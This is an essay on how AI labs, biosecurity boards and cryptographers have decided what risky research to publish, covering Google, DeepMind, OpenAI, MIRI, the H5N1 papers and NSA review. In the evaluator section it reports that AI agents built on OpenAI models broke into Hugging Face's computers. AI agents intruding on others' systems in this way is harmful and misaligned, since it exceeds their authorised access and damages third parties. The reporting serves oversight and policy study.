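A senior manager told the first paper's authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they did not need to hide from the real challenges.

None of these changes would have made misuse harder. The third paper is the clearest example. It describes a technique for getting a language model to reproduce text it was trained on, including personal data and a page of a Harry Potter novel. Someone could use the technique to extract private information, so a reviewer worried about misuse would have examined it most closely. After more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers, Google published the technique but left out the legal discussion, which was a danger mainly to companies that train language models.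 Publishing the technique may well have been right, since developers need to know about the leak to fix it.

#### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a team of 12 at Google that studied the ethics of AI. In 2020 Gebru, Mitchell, the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington and others wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argued that large language models use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudices from web text, and write so fluently that readers credit them with understanding. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. She questioned the order and set conditions for staying. Gebru said Google then fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

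Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper dwelt on potential harms without discussing efforts to reduce them. He told staff that the authors had submitted it for internal review a day before the deadline, and that reviewers needed two weeks. Several colleagues doubted that Google normally applied such standards. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that company reviewers had checked his own papers for sensitive disclosures but never for the quality of their literature reviews.

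Reuters could not establish whether the paper had gone through the "sensitive topics" process. Either way, the dispute was partly about who should judge a paper's scholarship. Peer reviewers normally look for gaps in a paper's coverage of the literature, and a conference on fairness and accountability accepted the paper and published it in March 2021. Google had no authority over Bender, who worked elsewhere, so its order had more effect on which names appeared on the paper than on whether it was published. Mitchell, whom Google had dismissed in February, was listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

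Dean conceded that "too many checks and balances can become cumbersome" and promised to improve the process. He also pointed out that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. That number is good evidence that Google did not suppress the subject as a whole, but it is less useful for judging how Google treated criticism of its own products, because a paper on responsible AI need not mention them.

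### Google DeepMind's embargo

In 2023 Google merged its main AI research group with DeepMind, a London laboratory it had owned since 2014. DeepMind was known for publishing openly. On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the merged company, Google DeepMind, had made publication harder. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former research scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

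Investing.com reported in *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) that researchers at Google DeepMind now needed several approvals to publish, and that certain papers had to wait six months. The Financial Times described the delayed papers as "strategic" work on generative AI, which produces text, images or video. It said researchers often had to persuade several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing.

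The stated aim of the embargo was commercial. A fixed six months for every strategic paper makes more sense as a head start for the company's own products than as a way to prevent misuse, because a delay for that purpose would depend on how long defenders needed to put protections in place.

Scientists told the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had held back research that showed Google's models performing poorly or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. One blocked paper reportedly described vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, and managers feared that publishing it would look like an attack on a rival. But a person close to Google DeepMind told the newspaper that DeepMind did not block papers on security flaws, though it did require researchers to give the affected company time to fix them. An outsider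 who knew only that the ChatGPT paper had not appeared could not have told whether DeepMind was avoiding the appearance of attacking a rival or following ordinary coordinated disclosure.

Google DeepMind replied that it was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to publish. The person close to the company said the changes helped researchers, who had grown frustrated at spending months on papers that managers later refused for strategic reasons. An early refusal does waste less work than a late one, but this does not address the complaint about which papers the company refuses.

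### Meta moves away from open release

Meta argued for years for the opposite policy. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* and released the weights of Llama 3.1, then one of the most capable language models that anyone could download.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, sets out when the company will withhold a model or stop developing it. The framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and Meta assigns the risk ratings itself. If a model would substantially help someone towards a catastrophic attack but not quite make it possible, Meta rates it as high risk and will not release it until the company has reduced the danger. If the model would uniquely enable such an attack, Meta rates it as critical and will stop developing it. The framework is more specific than Google's 2019 factors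 because each rating leads to a set action.

Five months later Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". By then Meta was spending heavily to catch up with OpenAI and Google and had lost some of its reasons to give its best work away, so either safety or commercial concerns could explain his statement.

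The Information reported in October 2025 that Meta had also added an extra review before publication for papers from FAIR, its long-established research laboratory. The change upset some staff, and Yann LeCun, who had founded the laboratory and built its reputation for openness, reportedly considered resigning. In November he announced that he was leaving to start a company. He also disagreed with Meta about the direction of its research, so the new review was at most part of the reason.

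### OpenAI's different rules for different work

OpenAI has several sets of rules, depending on the kind of finding. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* covers flaws that its researchers or models discover in other people's software. The company can make a flaw public when it has the vendor's permission or credible evidence that attackers are already exploiting the flaw. It can also pass information to government agencies and emergency response teams without the vendor's consent. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for software flaws, normally allows vendors 90 days for a repair. OpenAI commits to no strict timetable, so a vendor that ignores its warning cannot tell roughly when the flaw will become public.

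Economic research has caused a different dispute. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in 2025, alleged in an internal message that the company hesitated to publish studies that might cast AI in a negative light, according to Capacity's *Wave of departures hits OpenAI amid allegations of de-prioritising research*. WIRED, which first reported the story, said that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied in a message to staff that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, it should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them. A study of job losses would not help a criminal, so if Cunningham was right, safety cannot have been the reason for the hesitation. The allegation comes from one departing employee, and neither he nor OpenAI has published a list of the studies in question.

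#### Mathematics and physics in autumn 2026

OpenAI's most public dispute over release concerned its models' results in mathematics and science. In September 2026 the company announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems and that staff were discussing how best to inform the field. It had approached several leading mathematicians about forming an external advisory board, but they set up an independent body instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members are unpaid, offer advice to any AI company and publish their recommendations. AGMAI states that it has no power over any company's decisions.

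In early October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems or groups of results. It followed part of the group's advice, including publishing quickly, but left out the prompts it had used and the computing time for each problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Without these, other researchers could not easily test the company's statement that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

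Many mathematicians thought this was far too much at once. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, called the release a demonstration of power and urged colleagues to stop cooperating with OpenAI. It also noted that the advisory group's first statement opened by asking companies not to test advanced problems on internal models at all, The Indian Express reported in *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. Academics compared the influx to a "giant bomb", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, refused to slow down, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman defends OpenAI’s science blitz*.

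On 26 October OpenAI tried a more gradual approach with three further results. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as a form of raw research data. OpenAI asked outside experts, whom it called "shepherds", to organise the work of understanding the manuscripts, and they recommended a different kind of release for each result.

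| Field | Result | What the public received | Who would explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Proof of a conjecture about how waves behave, which also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension | The AI's manuscript | Any researcher who wished to |
| Computer science | Disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that certain logic problems have no fast solution | The AI's manuscript and a computer-checked proof | A group led by Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams |
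| Physics | Proof that certain quantum field theories exist in four dimensions | An announcement | A group of five led by David Gross, which would also decide on release |

UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* lists the members of the two groups. OpenAI sought no academic credit for its models' discoveries. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the experts would get credit for their explanations and would make sure the manuscripts acknowledged earlier human work.

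The physics result drew most of the complaints. A day earlier, AGMAI had warned against giving chosen people early access, which it believed borrows their prestige, favours some researchers over others and causes needless delay. It wanted companies to post results in an academic repository with formal proofs, explain how they had picked the problems, and pay for experts to interpret the answers.

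The Verge interviewed researchers about the new approach, and IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* gives a detailed summary in Chinese. Most of the researchers approved of consulting outsiders. Konstantin Kogler of the Institute for Advanced Study preferred three results to several hundred, but saw no reason to show a proof to a few famous scientists first. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, objected to a powerful company deciding who was included. He asked why OpenAI could not publish the proof and appoint an expert group at the same time, as it had done for computer science. The Stanford mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman was more sympathetic and expected any method to annoy somebody.

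OpenAI's models produced the first physics proof on 9 September, but the company postponed release until a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, was complete. That took until 16 October, according to the OpenAI statement that the mathematical physicist Peter Woit quotes in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. This reason explains the first 37 days of the delay, but not the ten days between then and the announcement, or the time after it. AGMAI made this argument when it called for immediate publication, writing that there was now "no scientific reason for delaying the release any further" (reposted by theHigherGeometer, 2026, a mathematics account on the social network Mastodon).

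The delay gave the five physicists time to study the work and identify the earlier research it drew on, but they could have done both after the manuscript was public. In *Getting Access*, Woit complained that the group was still keeping the proofs to itself in November. He also described an invitation-only workshop where some panels admitted only academics, because participants feared that people connected to the AI companies would take their ideas and develop them with better models. This is one critic's account, based partly on what others told him. If it is accurate, restricted access had led outside researchers to keep their own ideas secret.

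OpenAI delayed the physics proof to check it and to help people understand it. Nobody had suggested that the proof was dangerous, but OpenAI still faced accusations of favouritism and self-promotion. A company that withholds a result because of real danger can expect the same suspicion, and it cannot respond by publishing the result.

### Three small groups with opposite rules

Some much smaller groups all worry about the dangers of advanced AI and have little or nothing to sell, yet they have also chosen very different rules. Connor Leahy, the student who decided in 2019 not to release his copy of GPT-2, was involved in two of these groups.

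The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit whose researcher persuaded Leahy, adopted the strictest rule. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update* that research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Soares feared that new insights might help others build dangerous systems sooner. He also thought secrecy would help his researchers think, because they would not have to ask whether each idea was safe to share. The rule had exceptions, and MIRI kept publishing some of its more theoretical work.

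Most laboratories publish a paper unless somebody argues for holding it back, whereas at MIRI somebody had to argue for releasing it. This left the institute's donors funding work that they could not inspect. They learned how it had gone in December 2020, when MIRI reported that the research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. An open project could have failed too, but outsiders might have noticed earlier or suggested a way forward.

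EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. Leahy, one of the founders, explained the group's reasoning in June 2021 in *Why Release a Large Language Model?* He argued that the dangerous information was the discovery that simply making a language model larger gave such good results, and that OpenAI had already published it. Because any well-funded company or government could now build its own model, he thought keeping the weights secret would do little to stop powerful actors but would shut out academics and independent researchers who wanted to study how such models work and how they go wrong.

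This argument supports releasing a copy of something that several companies already have. It is much weaker for a model that is ahead of everyone else's, because the secret would still be worth keeping.

Leahy went on to co-found Conjecture, a London company that aimed to make advanced AI controllable. In July 2022 it published an internal policy for hazardous information with three levels:

- Only named individuals may know about a secret project.
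- Staff may discuss a private project within named groups, such as the whole company.
- Anyone may know about a public project.

The policy aimed to avoid speeding up the development of more powerful AI. Unlike MIRI's policy, it limited who inside the organisation could know something, as well as what could be made public. Such limits make leaks less likely but also keep colleagues from noticing one another's mistakes. Leahy's two positions are less contradictory than they look, because EleutherAI was releasing copies of a known kind of model, while Conjecture was protecting new ideas.

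All three groups have since changed. In 2024 MIRI turned mainly to policy and public communication, and it now campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Soares and the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued for the halt in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument contains no technique that anyone could misuse, so MIRI has good reason to spread it widely. By the end of 2024, Conjecture had turned to what it calls cognitive software, tools for building AI from parts that people can inspect.

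EleutherAI became a non-profit institute in 2023 and still publishes its models, but it has begun to take precautions before training them. In August 2025 its researchers worked with the UK's AI Security Institute and others on *Deep Ignorance*. They removed texts related to biological weapons from a model's training data, then tried to teach the finished model the missing material. The model resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of further training on such texts. It could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so the method does not stop a person who already has the right documents. But the method gives a group committed to open weights a precaution against misuse other than withholding the model.

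These groups disagreed about whether rivals would catch up anyway and whether outside researchers would do more good than harm with what they received, much as the reviewers in the 2019 exercise did. Commercial interest cannot explain most of the differences between the groups. If all the groups had to follow the same rule, at least two would have considered it a mistake.

### Telling a safety reason from a commercial one

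When a larger company holds back a paper, outsiders also have to work out why. Whittlestone and Ovadya warned in 2019 that laboratories might use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping their advances to themselves.

Suppose a company withholds ten papers in a year, three because they describe dangerous techniques and seven because they would help a competitor. It cites safety for the three dangerous papers and for four of the others, so only three of its seven safety claims are true. If outsiders believe all seven, the company has hidden four commercial secrets without harming its reputation. If they decide that such claims are usually excuses, they will also ignore the three real warnings. This doubt harms honest companies too, because outsiders cannot tell them apart from the others.

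The details of a decision sometimes suggest whether it was made out of concern about misuse or reputation. Cutting a method but keeping the conclusions, as was done in the study on AI-driven computer worms, fits a concern about misuse, while cutting criticism but keeping the method, as Google's reviewers did, fits a concern about reputation. Who was consulted is another clue, because lawyers and publicists can judge whether a paper will embarrass the company, but a security specialist is better placed to judge whether it will help an attacker. These clues are available only when somebody leaks the earlier draft or the internal rules, as staff at Google and DeepMind did.

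Companies often have more than one reason to withhold research. Publishing a new way to train language models might help a competitor catch up and also help criminals build a model without safeguards. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 cited both competition and safety for its omissions, and both reasons may have been true. In such cases it is useful to ask whether the company would have withheld the work for safety alone, though its own managers might find that hard to answer.

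#### The case for leaving it to the company

Companies have reasonable grounds for deciding for themselves what research to publish. They pay for the research, and their employees agree to keep trade secrets. Few people expect a drug company or a car maker to publish everything its scientists learn. A company that had to publish its best ideas immediately might also spend less on finding them.

A company's staff usually know its research best. The people who trained a model have seen how it fails, what it could do before they added safeguards, and what the next version can do. An outside panel would need weeks to learn this and would depend on the company to teach it.

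A company can also act quickly. OpenAI's policy allows it to warn the public about a software flaw without waiting for a committee if attackers are already using the flaw. A laboratory that finds something alarming in an unreleased model can restrict access the same day, before telling any outsider that the model exists.

These arguments apply most strongly to the first decision, which a company makes under time pressure with information only it has, and less strongly to never explaining that decision afterwards. A company could withhold a paper today, write down why, and show the record to an outside reviewer under a confidentiality agreement next month. This would barely slow the company down and would reveal no trade secret to a competitor. Whittlestone and Ovadya thought that established procedures of some kind could give such decisions legitimacy and make it harder to use the risk of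 misuse as a pretext for withholding work. The remaining difficulty is what the reviewer may tell others.

### What outside evaluators may publish

AI companies already let some outsiders examine their models. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists protection against "self-confirmation" as one purpose of this work, since staff may see what they hope to see in their own tests. The public benefits from outside testing only if it can learn the results.

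Companies can grant very different rights here. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, surveyed AI companies about their practices. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) includes these possible arrangements, here in rough order from the least company control to the most:

1. Evaluators publish on their own once the model is out, without the company's approval.
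2. The company promises in advance to print an independent report, uncut, in the document that accompanies the model.
3. Evaluators publish after the company has reviewed the report and possibly removed passages.
4. The company publishes the report itself after its own review.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". Both companies also planned to host "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside the company with much more access than ordinary testers. Later that month the leaders of several AI companies signed a one-page accord at the White House that included independent evaluation but contained no details on how to carry it out.

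An October Reuters article, carried by The Indian Express, described the negotiations that followed. Two people familiar with the talks said that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded staff would carry trade secrets to competitors. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. One source said Anthropic's position in some of the talks seemed to have shifted by 8 October.

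Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while the two sides built a working relationship. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major cuts.

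The replies would still allow the companies considerable control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic had chosen Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but had not yet settled how Faculty would report its findings. If Faculty counted as a new firm, Anthropic could approve its reports. OpenAI's exception for confidential information is also hard to limit, because competitors would often want the same facts that show how risky a model is. A contract that Reuters saw let a company bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without its consent.

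An investigation at OpenAI shows how a company's review can affect an outside report. In July 2026 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the computers of the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI allowed two non-profit groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits, and received more complete records only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI removed non-public information from their report, and the groups also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that their drafting and editing had been influenced by a worry that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in after an accident.

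A contract cannot remove that worry, because the company decides whom to invite next time. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in which evaluators set minimum conditions, among them independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

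On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, collected many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will publish two reports after four months inside the company. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential material, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a cut affects its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

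Under terms like these, Google's 2020 papers could have disclosed that the company had asked for changes. The terms for the other organisations vary. Transluce, which will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but thought they fell well short of Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers who had worked closely on the METR investigation said the arrangement would make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted. OpenAI had recently dismissed them over the way they shared information with outside collaborators.

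## Shared review in two other fields: bird flu research and cryptography

AI companies that let outsiders examine their models usually keep some control over what the outsiders publish. Researchers in bird flu and cryptography (the study of codes) have tried a different arrangement, in which they show risky papers to a single outside reviewer before publication. In 2011 an expert board advised two journals, through the US government, to cut details from papers on bird flu. Thirty years earlier, a study group had proposed that cryptography researchers send their papers to an intelligence agency.

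### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it by 2012 had died. It did not spread easily from person to person. In 2011 two teams produced versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists often use as a stand-in for humans. One team, led by Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, sent its paper to *Science*. The other, led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, sent its paper to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams, which wanted to learn whether the virus could adapt to humans naturally.

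The journals and their peer reviewers saw that the papers could also help someone cause a pandemic. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of outside experts, to review the papers. In 2007 the board had proposed a framework for such research, but according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, it was still waiting for an official response in 2011. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that there was also no precedent for withholding publicly funded results after researchers had submitted them to a journal.

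#### The advice to cut

In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In an explanation reprinted in the National Academies' *Official Statements* (2013), the members judged the possible harm to be "of unusually high magnitude" and greater than the benefits of publishing everything. They also accepted that the findings would help the world prepare for a pandemic, so the government began working on a secure way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them.

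On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day moratorium on experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible among mammals. They later extended it to about a year. The moratorium covered new experiments but did not settle what to do with the two finished papers, which the journals had agreed to hold back temporarily.

#### The meeting in Geneva

The World Health Organization (WHO) had its own cause for concern, because countries where the virus was circulating would have less reason to keep sharing samples if American advisers withheld the results from them. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams had obtained their samples through a WHO network. In 2011, after years of negotiation, WHO member states had adopted a framework under which countries share samples of dangerous flu viruses and receive some of the benefits from research on them.

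On 16 and 17 February the WHO brought 22 people to Geneva, including Fouchier, Kawaoka, a member of the American board and representatives of countries with H5N1. They read the full and shortened versions of both papers under tight security and agreed that cutting the papers was not workable. Nobody had a system for deciding who should receive the missing details, sending them securely around the world and keeping them confidential. Some participants added that other experts could easily work out what the journals had removed, because the methods were not new.

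CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reported a plan to publish both papers in full later. *The WHO Meeting on Controversial H5N1 Research* questions whether everyone had agreed to that. The WHO's own list of agreed points records only a "preference", from a public health perspective, for full disclosure, and only after a review of laboratory safety and a plan for explaining the research to the public.

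#### The reversal

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts, and heard new, non-public information. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the members unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

The majority thought neither revised paper would help anyone do harm in the near future, because neither seemed to describe a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals. They also thought the data could improve monitoring of wild viruses, and feared that withholding it would damage international cooperation. The minority believed someone could misuse Fouchier's paper almost immediately. They doubted that health officials would benefit soon, since existing monitoring could not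 detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread.

In the earlier example of the flaw-finding program, Amina and Tom agreed on every fact and differed only in how they weighed the harm of delay. The board's members, by contrast, disagreed about what the manuscript would enable a wrongdoer to do, even though they had all read it. Two of the 18 members picked at random would have agreed about Fouchier's paper only 53% of the time, but the board could still give one answer because it took a vote.

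Ken Berns, a member of the board, gave a reason for the reversal besides new information. He said in *One Study, Two Paths* that "they found out they couldn't make redaction work", because no agency was willing to run a system for passing on the details. If he was right, the board gave up its preferred option partly because nobody had built such a system. Both the majority and the minority called for one in March.

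The US health secretary accepted the new advice on 20 April, according to NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year.

The same board reviewed the papers for both journals, but each journal made its own decision about publication. The board had no legal power over publication, so the authors, the editors and the government could all have ignored it. The criteria were broad, essentially weighing harm against benefit, and the participants improvised much of the procedure. The dispute delayed the papers by several months and stopped a line of research for a year. The benefits were that the authors clarified their manuscripts and the board identified information that would be too dangerous to add.

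### American rules since 2012

After the dispute, the US government focused on reviewing research before paying for it. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces the rules up to 2024.

| Date | Measure | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Policy on "dual use research of concern" | Funding agencies review work that involves any of 15 pathogens and toxins and could have any of seven dangerous effects |
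| February 2013 | Health department framework for H5N1 | Officials above the funding agency check proposals against seven conditions |
| September 2014 | Policy for institutions | Universities and other recipients of federal money oversee such research themselves |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | The government stops funding work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible |
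| 2017 | New guidance and health department framework | Review depends on the pathogen a project might create; the department's pause ends |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | One set of rules replaces the separate ones and covers more research |
| May 2025 | Executive order | The White House orders stricter rules and a suspension of risky projects |
| July 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | The government bans federal funding for the most dangerous work and creates a single review body |

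The 2012 policy still covered publication. It directed agencies to consider the content, timing and possibly the distribution of results, the same three choices that Ovadya and Whittlestone later described for AI. If other precautions were not enough, an agency could ask researchers to voluntarily remove material from their paper, classify the research as secret, or refuse to fund it.

One of the 2013 conditions was that the virus could plausibly arise in nature. Epstein considers this the most important condition, because research on a pathogen that would otherwise never exist creates a danger without helping anyone prepare for a real one. The 2017 guidance kept a version of the condition, but the 2024 policy left it out.

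#### Shared criteria, few reviews

Officials reviewed only four proposals under the health department's 2017 framework. They approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of another, and rejected the last. Epstein writes that this small number surprised the people who had helped devise the policy. In a survey he cites, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create the kind of pathogens the framework covers. Either many of them misunderstood the definition, or most of the relevant research never reached the reviewers.

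People can also disagree about whether a shared rule applies because they define its terms differently. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded "gain-of-function" research at a laboratory in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who led NIH's infectious disease institute, insisted that it had not. Epstein explains that Paul meant any research that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant research that required the special review.

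#### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that institutions had already prepared for it. That month the White House ordered a replacement. NIH then ended funding for dangerous projects run by foreign bodies in "countries of concern" or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended funding for other dangerous projects, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the government had missed its deadlines for the new rules.

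The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), requires researchers applying for federal money to state in writing whether their work could create a more dangerous pathogen. If so, a committee at their own institution assesses the risks and benefits, and then a single independent body for the whole government makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable. That body may audit up to a quarter of the statements from researchers who reported no such risk. If the rules are broken, the institution can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years.

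The policy gave federal agencies 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days to issue guidance. Suspended projects stay on hold in the meantime, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomed the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, noting that it prohibits experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Other experts fear it will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026).

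The new body reviews funding proposals, so publication review is still largely up to the journals. The policy suggests that journals consider setting up special procedures for risky manuscripts, but does not require them to. As a condition of a grant, agencies can require researchers to take precautions when sharing information, such as warning a journal before submitting a paper. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), states that the government does not intend to impede publishing.

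Federal agencies now share criteria, a procedure and a reviewer, although each agency still makes the final decision on its own grants. A laboratory with no federal money can ignore these rules unless it hopes to receive some later. Epstein explains that the government would need a new law, or new regulations under an existing one, to regulate privately funded research. The rules have also burdened the researchers they cover. The pause that began in 2014 lasted more than three years, and many institutions prepared for a 2024 policy that the government soon replaced.

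### The cryptographers' voluntary scheme

Cryptography was mostly a government subject until the 1970s, when university researchers began publishing powerful new methods. This worried the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, explains that the NSA feared foreign governments might adopt codes it could not break, or discover weaknesses in their existing ones. Open research could also expose American codes, and some of the equipment in use dated from soon after the Second World War.

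#### Threats and secrecy orders

In 1977 Joseph Meyer warned a professional society of engineers that presenting certain papers at its symposium might break the law on arms exports. He gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The society went ahead with the symposium. Professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would back them legally. The government took no action, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

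The government did act against George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee. In 1978, after his university applied for a patent on an encryption device he had invented, the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret. He faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he told anyone except federal agents how it worked. The office did not justify the order or explain how he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a device that scrambled telephone calls. After public protests, the government lifted both orders within the year.

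The next dispute was over research grants. The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, had agreed to show cryptography proposals to the NSA. In summer 1980 the NSA objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the widely used RSA code. It argued that publishing their results would seriously damage national security, and suggested that they ask the NSA for funding instead. Landau recalls in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that the affair made the front page of the *New York Times*.

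The foundation funded both men, but it required Adleman to allow it up to 60 days before publication to review any results that might need to be secret. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to this wording and negotiated different terms. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

#### How the scheme worked

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. The nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy was necessary without the clearance to see secret evidence, which none of them had sought. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme.

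They recommended a trial with these steps:

1. The NSA consults the technical societies and announces which subjects it wants to see.
2. Authors send it their manuscripts when they submit them to a journal.
3. The NSA promptly returns each manuscript with any proposed cuts, changes or delays, and explains them as far as it can.
4. An author who disagrees can appeal to a committee of five. The NSA's director appoints two members and the president's science adviser appoints three.

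The authors and journals did not have to take part, and could ignore both the NSA and the appeal committee.

Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real codes. He also feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review, and that the government would use the group's report to justify it.

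By 1982 authors had sent the NSA about 46 papers. The NSA raised security concerns about two of them, and both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction, according to Wallerstein. The NSA still feared that a major breakthrough might be published before it could react, because the journals were reviewing the papers at the same time.

The scheme gave the field a shared procedure and a shared reviewer, but no public test for what counted as a danger. At first, authors lost almost no time because the two reviews ran in parallel, and about 96% of the papers came back without a security objection. These figures are reassuring about the papers that authors chose to send, but they don't show how many authors stayed away or avoided a subject because they expected trouble.

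#### How it faded

The scheme seems to have faded gradually. It had worked because the field was unusually small, with a few dozen researchers who mostly knew one another and fewer than 100 papers a year. Wallerstein recorded that the NSA already expected more people to enter the field as businesses became interested. A 1981 study published by the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, found that banks and other civilian users also increasingly needed strong codes. As that demand grew, more people had a reason to publish and no particular tie to the NSA.

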